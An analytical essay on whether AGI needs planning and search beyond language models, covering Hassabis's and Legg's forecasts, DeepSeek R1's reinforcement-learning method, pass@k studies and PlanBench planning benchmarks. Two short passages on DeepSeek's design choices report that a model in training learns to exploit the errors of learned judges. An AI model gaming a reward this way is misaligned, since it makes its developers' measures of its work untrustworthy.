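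Memory is the gap the camp named most consistently. Legg and Hassabis both raised it in their first interviews, and Hassabis was still raising it in April 2026. The camp also kept naming creativity, whether the test was finding a hidden gem by search, asking a good scientific question or inventing Go.

Continual learning is partly a new name for an old complaint. Legg's example of hearing a name and remembering it the next day already describes a system that learns from one experience after training. Hassabis later went further, wanting experience to change the model itself and make it better at its work. Consistency first appeared on the list in January 2025, and introspection in April 2026. Efficient use of the context window, which Hassabis mentioned in January 2026, is a narrower version of the memory problem.

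Video is only partly off the list of missing abilities. Gemini could take in video from its first version, so the simple gap that Legg described in 2023 closed within months, but two years later he still considered visual understanding fragile. Factual accuracy stopped appearing as a separate item in Hassabis's short lists, but nothing he said implies that he thought it was solved. A few sentences in an interview are not a full inventory, so leaving an item out is weaker evidence than including it.

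These changes move the forecast away from the narrow claim that AGI needs explicit search over a world model. In 2024 Hassabis named both the missing ability and the mechanism that would supply it. In 2026 he was more certain about which abilities were missing than about the mechanism, and most of those abilities fall under the broad claim that AGI needs something beyond pretraining. Whether it is fair to revise the list this way is a separate question from whether language models really lack the abilities on it.

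### How sure is the camp that an idea is missing?

Hassabis appears to have become less confident that AGI needs a new breakthrough. Asked in a June 2025 interview whether AI needed one, he said in effect that it did and that work on it was under way, according to Yeniçağ's Turkish report, *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. In January 2026 he only leaned that way, and by late April he put the odds at about even.

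According to StationLM, Hassabis split those even odds between the possibility that existing techniques would scale up to AGI "with some innovation and incremental innovation" and the possibility that one or two big ideas remained to be found. Even the first possibility involves plenty of research, so he was not giving a 50% chance that scaling alone will suffice. His existing techniques also include more than pretraining. The interviewer had asked about pretraining, reinforcement learning from human feedback and chain of thought, and Hassabis was "pretty sure" that all of them would be in the final architecture. If existing techniques do scale up to AGI, a reasoning model could turn out to be nearly sufficient even though a pretrained network alone is not.

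The April statements don't fully agree. The Decoder wrote in its report on the 20VC interview that AGI still required several major advances, which sounds more demanding than an even chance of needing one or two ideas. Because this is the outlet's paraphrase, the difference may be only in the wording. Hassabis did say in the interview that scaling was still bringing gains, though "a bit less than they were at the start".

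Google DeepMind's researchers have also left the matter open. In September 2026 the company launched the DeepMind Institute, a venue for essays about AGI and its consequences (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Two months later it published *What comes after AGI?*, an essay in which the research scientist Tim Genewein (2026) set out four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up models and data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among many agents, and AI systems that improve themselves.

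*Что будет после AGI* (2026), a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT, lists four areas where Genewein considers current models weak: continual learning, building models of the world, making decisions, and creating fundamentally new concepts. According to the summary, he says researchers disagree on whether improving present architectures can remove these weaknesses or whether the field needs new approaches. He also thinks scaling doesn't guarantee every necessary ability.

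The four weaknesses Genewein describes overlap heavily with the lists Hassabis gave in interviews. But Genewein's essay is about what follows AGI, so he may not think all four must be fixed before AGI arrives. The essay is also one researcher's view and may not represent the company's position.

The estimates of falling costs in *Что будет после AGI* give the scaling view some support. According to the essay, computing power per dollar has risen by about 1.5 times a year, while training algorithms have become three to six times more efficient each year. Genewein calculates that a task needing $1 billion of computation today might need only $1,000 in ten years. Even with the lower efficiency estimate, the two gains multiply to a 4.5-fold improvement a year, or more than three-million-fold over a decade. Falling costs on that scale would help both plain scaling and search, whose cost was one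 of Patel's objections in 2024.

A longer DeepMind paper from June 2026 covers the same four routes, and its researchers are just as cautious about how far they lead. They write that predictions of when progress will level off, and at what level of ability, "will remain difficult and uncertain", in a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*.

### The dates beside the lists

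Legg's forecast is older than language models. Around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he concluded that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades and that this would favor algorithms that could use both. He expected that during the 2020s researchers would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. In a 2011 blog post he forecast the arrival of human-level AI with a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates, which peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028. Measured from 2011, that curve gives a 50% chance by about 2027. His estimate had hardly changed by 2023, when he told Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

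Legg based his date on trends in computing and data, not on a count of missing abilities, and he fitted the list of those abilities into the time available. According to Google DeepMind, in December 2025 he kept his 50% estimate for 2028 but applied it to "minimal AGI", and he put full AGI within a decade.

Hassabis's dates have moved around more. The table converts each statement into calendar years.

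| Date | Statement by Hassabis | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Wouldn't be surprised by AGI-like systems within a decade | By 2034 |
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| June 2025 | Perhaps a 50% chance in five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| December 2025 | Could be five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| 7 April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
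| 29 April 2026 | "2030 or something like this" | About 2030 |
| Soon after Google's May 2026 conference | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The June 2025 figure comes from Yeniçağ. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports both the December 2025 figure, which Hassabis gave to Axios, and the October 2026 figure, from an interview with The Wall Street Journal's magazine.

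Between December 2025 and October 2026, his forecast shortened from 5–10 years to 2–3 years. That is a large change, but the October window falls inside the one he gave in January 2025, because he had moved his dates back during 2025 before bringing them forward again. On 20VC he said that his assessment hadn't changed since 2010, when Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years. This is roughly right, since most of his windows include 2030, but the windows have changed.

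News reports differ on what he had said before October. The magazine gave his earlier 2026 estimate as three to five years, while other outlets cited longer periods from Davos and from a February summit in India, as Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026) noted. Most of the difference comes from his own statements. He said five to ten years at Davos in January, and by the spring he was saying about 2030, then roughly four years away.

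In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, compared the Davos interview with a talk that Hassabis gave at Stanford soon after Google's May conference. The two forecasts have only the year 2031 in common. In the account by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), which co-hosted the talk, Hassabis was much more confident and said that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity". Marcus sided with the slower forecast and argued that the reasons Hassabis gave at Davos still held, above all the lack of real invention.

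Marcus has a point about the reasons. Hassabis's list of missing abilities in April was nearly the same as in January, but his forecast date for AGI had moved several years closer. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with autonomous agents, which he described in May as a practice run for AGI. For the abilities still missing in October, it cites his April list. The shorter forecast therefore seems to reflect a belief that researchers will close the gaps quickly, not that they have already closed them. Differences in definition may also play a part, since at Davos he counted physical skill as part of AGI and said that robotics was still far behind.

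By October, Hassabis had moved from running DeepMind to chairing it. Tom's Guide reported that he acknowledged choosing some of his language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

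## Are reasoning models the search that the camp asked for?

When Hassabis told Patel in early 2024 that large models needed AlphaZero-like planning on top, nobody had released a reasoning model. OpenAI launched o1 that September, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. R1 is more useful than o1 for judging the forecast because DeepSeek published its training method and the approaches it tried and dropped.

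### How a reasoning model is trained

DeepSeek began with R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without worked examples. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained network with 671 billion parameters, or weights. The training that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes repeats four steps:

1. Sample: the model writes 16 answers to the same problem, each with its own chain of thought. The answers differ because the model draws each token at random from its probabilities.
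2. Check: a program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. A correct answer to a maths problem earns 1 and a wrong one 0. DeepSeek also gave a reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the final answer.
3. Compare: the algorithm works out how each answer did relative to the other answers in its group.
4. Adjust: training changes the network so that better-than-average answers become more likely and worse-than-average answers less likely.

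The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the advantage. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers, then

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. If we ignore the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Each correct answer has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433=+1.73$, and each wrong one has $(0-0.25)/0.433=-0.58$. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all eight were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

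The method also limits how far the model can move in one update. Let $\rho_i$ be the new probability of answer $i$ divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises the group's average of

$$\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D$$

The clip function keeps $\rho_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which removes the incentive to make a good answer much more likely all at once. $D$ measures the model's drift from a reference copy of itself, and $\beta$, which DeepSeek set to 0.001, scales the penalty for that drift. The formula does not directly reward planning, checking or trying a second approach.

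### What the training did for R1

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero throughout training on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition with numerical answers. Over the 10,400 training steps, the model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and explored alternatives. At one stage it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often.

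R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added training on readable examples and on general tasks such as writing. R1 scored 79.8%, and it solved 61.8% of a larger collection of 2024 competition problems, using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 24.7% of the same collection and wrote an average of 711 tokens.

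DeepSeek acknowledged that its pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model could have picked up some reasoning habits before reinforcement learning began. To check this, DeepSeek repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning therefore helped even without examples from an earlier reasoning model, but the score was much lower than R1-Zero's.

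Pretraining also mattered a great deal. In DeepSeek's first experiments, two smaller models wrote longer answers but began to repeat themselves and made no meaningful progress on the AIME. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, said in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that he thought the same approach would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. He compared this to a pigeon, which won't get far at chess however hard it thinks. This is evidence for the camp's claim that language models are necessary, as well as its claim that they are not sufficient, because deliberation worked only on top of a good enough language model.

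### How R1-Zero compares with AlphaGo Zero

The two systems share some parts and differ in others.

| Part | AlphaGo Zero | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gives each legal move a probability | Gives each possible next token a probability |
| Value estimate | A network output for every position | None; the group's average reward is the baseline |
| Tree | 1,600 simulations before each training move | None; each answer is a single sequence of tokens |
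| Model of consequences | The exact rules of Go | No separate model, only what the network has learned |
| Training data | Its own games, with the search's preferred moves as targets | Its own answers, weighted by reward |
| Win condition | The score at the end of the game | A known answer or a set of tests |

The policy and the win condition carry over most directly. To keep the win condition reliable, DeepSeek didn't use learned judges for reasoning problems, because it had found that a model in training learns to exploit their mistakes. It also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically. For writing and open-ended questions, it relied more on human-labelled examples and used learned judges only briefly.

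Brown thinks people exaggerate this limitation. According to Latent Space, he pointed to Deep Research, an OpenAI product that performs well on tasks without an easily verifiable measure of success. Its performance is evidence that reasoning models can be useful on such tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the ability came from training on tasks with checkable answers.

Both systems learn from data they generate themselves, but AlphaGo Zero gets more information from each game than R1-Zero gets from each answer. AlphaGo Zero's search supplies a target for every move, while R1-Zero gets one score for the whole answer, which is applied to every token, including false starts in a correct answer. The personal blog post *AlphaGo, Search, and Automated AI Research* explains that only one of several hundred moves in a game may have decided the result, so rewarding them all is mostly noise. R1-Zero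 compensated by training on more data. At 512 answers per step, it learned from about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days.

R1-Zero also has no opponent. AlphaGo Zero always faced a player of its own strength, so the challenge grew as it improved, whereas people had to choose R1-Zero's problems. Brown described AlphaGo's development as three steps: learning from human games, spending more computation on each move, and self-play. Language models have equivalents of the first two, in pretraining and reasoning, but he said they don't yet have the third, and he doubted that self-play would transfer easily. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, but it has no such useful end point in a subject like mathematics.

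DeepSeek deliberately left out the value network. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that developers often use on language models, trains this second network to predict the final reward from a partial answer. The value network is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot of computation. The reward is also hard to predict, because a later step in a long chain of thought may reverse an earlier one. An error halfway through therefore doesn't mean that the final answer will be wrong. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a maths benchmark, PPO came close to DeepSeek's simpler method after careful tuning, so the value network did not prevent learning.

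It is harder to say whether R1 searches a tree. When R1 tries one approach, notices that it fails and returns to an earlier idea, the text records a path through a tree of possibilities. Everything it has written stays in its input, so it can go back to any earlier point. When it writes "this can't be right", it evaluates a branch, and when it works out what follows from an assumption, it uses some kind of model of the problem. The chain of thought could therefore serve as the tree, the value estimate and the world model.

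However, nothing guarantees that the chain of thought will do this. A language model can write that a branch is bad and follow it anyway, as Gemini did in Hassabis's chess games.

### Explicit search over text

Before reasoning models, researchers tried to add tree search to language models from outside. In 2023, Yao and colleagues proposed Tree of Thoughts, which has a language model explore several lines of reasoning, look ahead and backtrack from poor ones. People designed the search structure, and the model proposed and judged ideas within it.

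DeepSeek tried a method closer to AlphaGo's. It had the model divide its answers into marked reasoning steps and ran Monte Carlo tree search over them, guided by a value model. As in AlphaGo Zero's central loop, it then planned to train both the policy and the value model on the answers the search found, and to repeat the process with the improved models.

DeepSeek could not get the loop to work at scale. Text has so many possible continuations that it capped the number of branches at each node, which could leave the search stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The search also depended on the value model at every step, and a fine-grained value model was hard to train.

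The company also dropped process reward models, which score each step of an answer instead of only the result. It gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned judge invites the model to exploit its errors, and retraining the judge takes more computation.

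These failures are limited evidence against the narrow claim. DeepSeek warned that they don't show that either method is incapable of producing good reasoning models. It also found that tree search can improve answers when a good value model is already available, but its attempt to use search to improve the model itself over repeated rounds failed.

Parallel sampling is a simpler form of search. The model writes several complete answers independently, and the system selects the most common one or uses a verifier to choose. The answers aren't connected in a tree, so one attempt can't build on another. Google's Deep Think mode for Gemini also follows several lines of thought in parallel.

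DeepSeek's results suggest that parallel sampling adds to the gains from reasoning training but can't replace that training. Taking the most common answer raised R1's AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%. With 64 attempts per problem, R1 got at least one correct answer on 90.0% of problems, so a perfect verifier could have raised the score a few more points. Voting can't correct a mistake that most attempts share, and GPT-4o improved only from 9.3% to 13.4% with a vote over 64 answers.

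### What OpenAI has said about o1

Brown built poker programs before he joined OpenAI, and he brought the idea that language models should think before they respond. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast episode recorded after o1's launch, he used AlphaGo as his classic example of the benefit of thinking longer. He said it took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably worse than the best humans if it had to move instantly. But he also said that Monte Carlo tree search, which suited Go, didn't work in poker. He was impressed that o1's way of thinking for longer applied to many domains.

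Brown said the team had discussed at length how to make a model backtrack and correct itself. They then tried simply letting it think for longer, at least as a baseline, and these abilities emerged almost by themselves. Hunter Lightman, a colleague, had doubted that a model that only predicted the next token would ever backtrack. He changed his mind when he read the chains of thought of a new model that had also outscored all the team's specialised maths systems.

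The researchers didn't give o1's algorithm, and OpenAI hid the model's full chain of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons, so outsiders had to guess how it worked. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, from late 2024, argued that o1 produces one long chain of thought and that the only search happens during training, as reinforcement learning tries out different behaviour. Its author had previously thought that o1 scored individual steps and ran a shallow search.

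*o1 a technical primer* compared four hypotheses about how OpenAI trained o1. OpenAI might have trained only on successful chains of thought, rewarded individual steps, used AlphaZero-style search to guide the model, or built chains that contained mistakes followed by corrections. According to the primer, the leading theory was that o1 was a single model that ran without a verifier when in use.

R1 made the simple explanation more plausible. Without tree search or step rewards, it scored 79.8% on the AIME against o1's 79.2%. The simple method was therefore enough to reach o1's level in mathematics, though this doesn't show that OpenAI used it. A reader of Interconnects suggested that a company could search for good answers during training and then teach the model to reproduce the result as a single chain, so that the finished model would show no sign of a tree.

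OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't described their leading models of 2026 in as much detail as DeepSeek described R1. Among other things, they haven't said whether they reward individual steps, whether tree search generates any of the training data, how many chains run in parallel or how the system chooses between them. OpenAI has given general descriptions. For example, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* attributes the team's Olympiad result to general-purpose reinforcement learning. R1 therefore shows that a strong reasoning model doesn't need explicit search, but not whether the strongest current models use it.

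### Does the training add abilities or only sharpen them?

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and improved far beyond it. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning also takes a language model beyond its initial abilities. They suspected that it mostly increases how often the model produces outputs it could already produce occasionally.

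Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. A made-up example with two problems shows how training could raise the score at $k=1$ and lower it at $k=256$.

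| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

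A model with hundreds of attempts at a maths problem might guess the answer, so the team read the chains of thought for some of the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had produced at least one valid chain for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very hard.

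They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. It was high, similar to that of the base model's own more typical answers, and they concluded that the reasoning was already present in the base model. This part of the evidence is thin because it covers 16 answers from each model on only two problems.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's chains of thought beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. Yue and colleagues concluded that imitating a stronger model can add new reasoning patterns, whereas current reinforcement learning doesn't. But the patterns were new only to the smaller model, and R1 had acquired its skill partly through reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show where the patterns originally came from.

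A later paper, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), offers an explanation for the lost problems. It locates the losses in borderline problems, which the base model rarely solves. Because training uses a limited number of samples, it can settle on a common wrong approach before sampling the rare correct one. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 72% chance of containing no correct answer. The paper proposes a way to preserve these rare solutions but doesn't claim to create solutions that the base model lacks.

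*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the conclusion of Yue and colleagues. It tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of them, including some from a benchmark that wasn't used in training. As training continued, it also became unable to solve more and more problems it had once been able to solve, which hid the gain in the overall score.

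A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its success rate is one in 1,000, it will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, and it has about a 23% chance of solving the problem in another 256 attempts without further training. A second experiment in the same paper is more persuasive. When the model was trained only on the hardest group of problems, its overall pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

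The two positions are closer than they look, because improving small skills can make a long solution possible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is about 1 in 27,000, so it would probably fail even with 256 attempts. If practice on easier problems raised the success rate per step to 95%, the model would solve the whole problem about 36% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

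AlphaGo Zero also learned partly by sharpening. In the earlier worked example, its search raised a move from a 1% prior to an 87% training target. The program became superhuman by repeating such improvements over millions of games, each time from a stronger starting point. Making rare successes common can therefore lead to discovery, as long as the gains keep building on one another.

Other papers suggest that training does narrow the model's range. According to *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026), a model's answers to problems it has trained on become so alike that an outsider can use the similarity to identify those problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how a model internally represents arithmetic errors, and concluded that training improved behaviour by changing which outputs the model favours, without reshaping those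 representations. This may not hold for other kinds of reasoning.

Users benefit from the improvement at one attempt either way. A correct answer among a base model's 256 attempts helps them only if something can pick it out, and Yue and colleagues stressed that they weren't using the 256-attempt score to measure practical usefulness. They also left open whether far more reinforcement learning would take a model beyond what its base model can do. Outsiders can't run their comparison on a leading closed model unless the developer gives them access to its base model.

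### Two readings of the same result

Reasoning models can be read as a success for the planning-and-search camp. Legg wanted a System 2 that would reason step by step, and Hassabis wanted models that could chain lines of thought together. The first large gain after these interviews came from adding deliberation and reinforcement learning to a pretrained network. In the discussion of *o1 a technical primer*, one contributor compared o1 with AIXI. In this comparison, the language model is the predictor and its chain of thought is an implicit search for good decisions, which is nearly the combination Legg had described.

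Some of OpenAI's researchers had reached the same view about the limits of pretraining. Brown told Latent Space that developers would run out of affordable ways to enlarge models before they reached superintelligence, "unless you have a reasoning paradigm". This supports the middle claim, that AGI needs trained deliberation at test time, but it also means the camp can't take sole credit for the prediction. The result also fits Amodei's scaling view.

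The other reading is that the camp's narrow claim failed. Hassabis's 2024 remarks about adding planning search on top of the model suggested a separate component, and R1 has none. DeepSeek tried adding one modeled on AlphaGo and got better results without it. Brown, despite his background in search, told Latent Space that larger models develop a world model implicitly and that he saw no need to build one explicitly.

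A defender of the narrow claim could reply that R1's chain of thought is itself a search, and that the network's knowledge is its world model. But if any competent chain of thought counts as search over a world model, the narrow claim no longer predicts anything that the middle claim doesn't, because all it added was the requirement that the search be explicit.

The better defence is that R1 isn't an AGI. The narrow claim was about what general intelligence requires, and a model that does well on competition mathematics without a search tree might still need one to plan over months or to act in the physical world. The claim was a poor guide to the next advance after 2024, but it remains open as a claim about AGI.

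A fair test would resemble DeepMind's 2017 tournament, which compared the same AlphaGo Zero network with and without search. Stanford's course slides on reasoning (2026) use that comparison to introduce the question of whether language models have a general equivalent. For a language model, the test would also have to compare tree search with a longer chain of thought that uses the same total computation. R1's results don't include that comparison, so they don't show whether a good tree search would have made better use of the computation.

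## Do language models need a separate planner or world model?

Researchers have studied automated planning for decades, and their standard problems suit this question well. Each problem has exact rules, so a program can check any proposed plan. Researchers can also give the same problem to a language model and to a classical planner, a search program designed for this kind of task.

They usually write the problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A state is a list of the facts that are currently true. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. If the preconditions of action $a$ hold in state $s$, the next state is

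$$f(s,a)=\big(s\setminus \mathrm{del}(a)\big)\cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action is executed and all the goal facts are true at the end. The PDDL description is thus a complete, hand-written world model. The language model gets it in the prompt and only has to plan with it.

### Blocksworld and its disguise

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) presents about 26,250 prompts that test planning and related skills. Most of the published results come from Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top.

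Suppose a blue block sits on an orange one, with a red and a yellow block beside them, and the goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. The hand can't pick up the orange block first because the blue one is on top of it. The shortest plan takes four steps.

PlanBench also includes disguised versions of its problems. In Mystery Blocksworld, unrelated words replace the names of the actions and facts. A clear block becomes a "province" object, an empty hand becomes "harmony", and instead of one block being on another, one object "craves" another. Here is the same plan in both vocabularies, with the blue block as object b and the orange block as object c.

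| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

A classical planner performs equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. A system that relies on what people have written about stacking blocks should do much worse on the second.

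Early language models did badly on the first version and almost completely failed the second. In the updated PlanBench paper, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 34.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that the best model without reasoning training, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, had reached 62.6% by September 2024. No such model they tested reached 5% on the disguised problems. When they gave GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the disguised words back into Blocksworld terms, its score rose only to 10%.

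### Why Kambhampati thought language models can't plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University whose group created PlanBench, concluded from results like these that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves. He, Valmeekam and colleagues made this argument in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They thought the models were recalling roughly suitable plans from their training data, which would explain why changing the names hurt performance so much.

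One argument from Kambhampati and colleagues is that a language model can't be reasoning in a principled way, because it takes a constant amount of time to produce the next token however hard the question is, while some planning problems require far more work than others. A chain of thought weakens this argument, because a model can write more tokens for a harder problem. The researchers anticipated this reply, but said that prompting for intermediate steps or training on them changes the original question.

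They also distinguished knowing about a subject from assembling a plan that works. A model can list the usual parts of a wedding, but an executable plan has to account for how those parts interfere with each other. In Blocksworld, for example, suppose the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and all three blocks start on the table. Putting A on B first achieves half the goal, but the hand then has to remove A before it can move B onto C. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that many claims of planning ability came from tasks where such interactions didn't matter or a person quietly resolved them.

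Finally, they argued that a language model can't fix a bad plan by criticising it. In an earlier experiment, the group had asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise some correct colourings and replaced them.

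### A language model with outside critics

Kambhampati didn't want to leave language models out of planning. He regards them as broad but unreliable sources of ideas, and his proposed system, LLM-Modulo, lets them guess while other programs check. It works as a loop:

1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. Critics examine the plan. Hard critics test whether it is correct, for instance by running it through VAL, a program that validates PDDL plans. Soft critics judge matters such as style or a user's preferences, and may themselves be language models.
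3. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt. A criticism may say only that the plan failed, or it may list every error or suggest a repair.
4. The language model proposes another plan. The loop ends when all the hard critics accept a plan or the system runs out of attempts.

The system is sound, meaning it never returns an invalid plan, as long as the hard critics encode the rules correctly. It isn't guaranteed to find a valid plan when one exists, because the language model might never generate one.

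In the group's tests, the loop solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. It solved only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of ordinary Blocksworld problems on a single attempt. If it had an independent 34.3% chance of solving each problem in every round, it would solve 99.8% within 15 rounds. The actual result of 82% suggests that the model hardly ever guessed a valid plan for some problems, even with feedback.

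LLM-Modulo gives the planning-and-search camp only part of what it asked for. It has a separate world model, but its critics use that model to judge finished plans, and no component searches ahead through a tree of possible actions as AlphaGo did. Kambhampati and colleagues chose not to have the language model simply translate problems for a classical planner, because many practical problems don't fit the restricted language that a planner accepts.

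*SokoBench* (2026) tried the translation design on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A reasoning model describes the puzzle in PDDL, a classical planner solves it, and the model gets up to three attempts to fix any errors. This pipeline took considerably longer than having the model reason alone, so using a fast planner doesn't necessarily make the whole system fast.

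### What changed with o1

Kambhampati's group revised part of its account in September 2024 because of results from OpenAI's o1-preview. The model solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when random strings of characters replaced the names. Valmeekam and colleagues described earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner. They speculated that o1 might be a system like AlphaGo, with pieces of a chain of thought as its moves.

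They also found that the improvement was fragile. The 600 problems have only three to five blocks and take at most 16 steps. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview scored 23.6%, even without any disguise. It was also poor at recognising impossible tasks. Of 100 Blocksworld problems with unachievable goals, it called 27 impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. For most of the rest, it returned an empty plan without explanation.

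Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer, averaging about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took about 40 seconds and cost 42 cents per problem. Using a language model for a problem already written in PDDL made little practical sense, even where the model could plan.

### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran a much harder comparison. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each language model received the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt, without tools or feedback. VAL checked the result.

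The paper mainly compared the language models with LAMA, a strong classical planner that had one processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and 30 minutes per task. It also included a disguised copy of every task, with all the names replaced by random strings. The first version tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. A revised version, retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, added newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

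| System | Standard tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised tasks solved, of 360 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | None |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | −6% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

On the standard tasks, GPT-5 matched LAMA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best planner from the competition, which solved 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved more of the disguised tasks than LAMA, even though it couldn't rely on familiar words.

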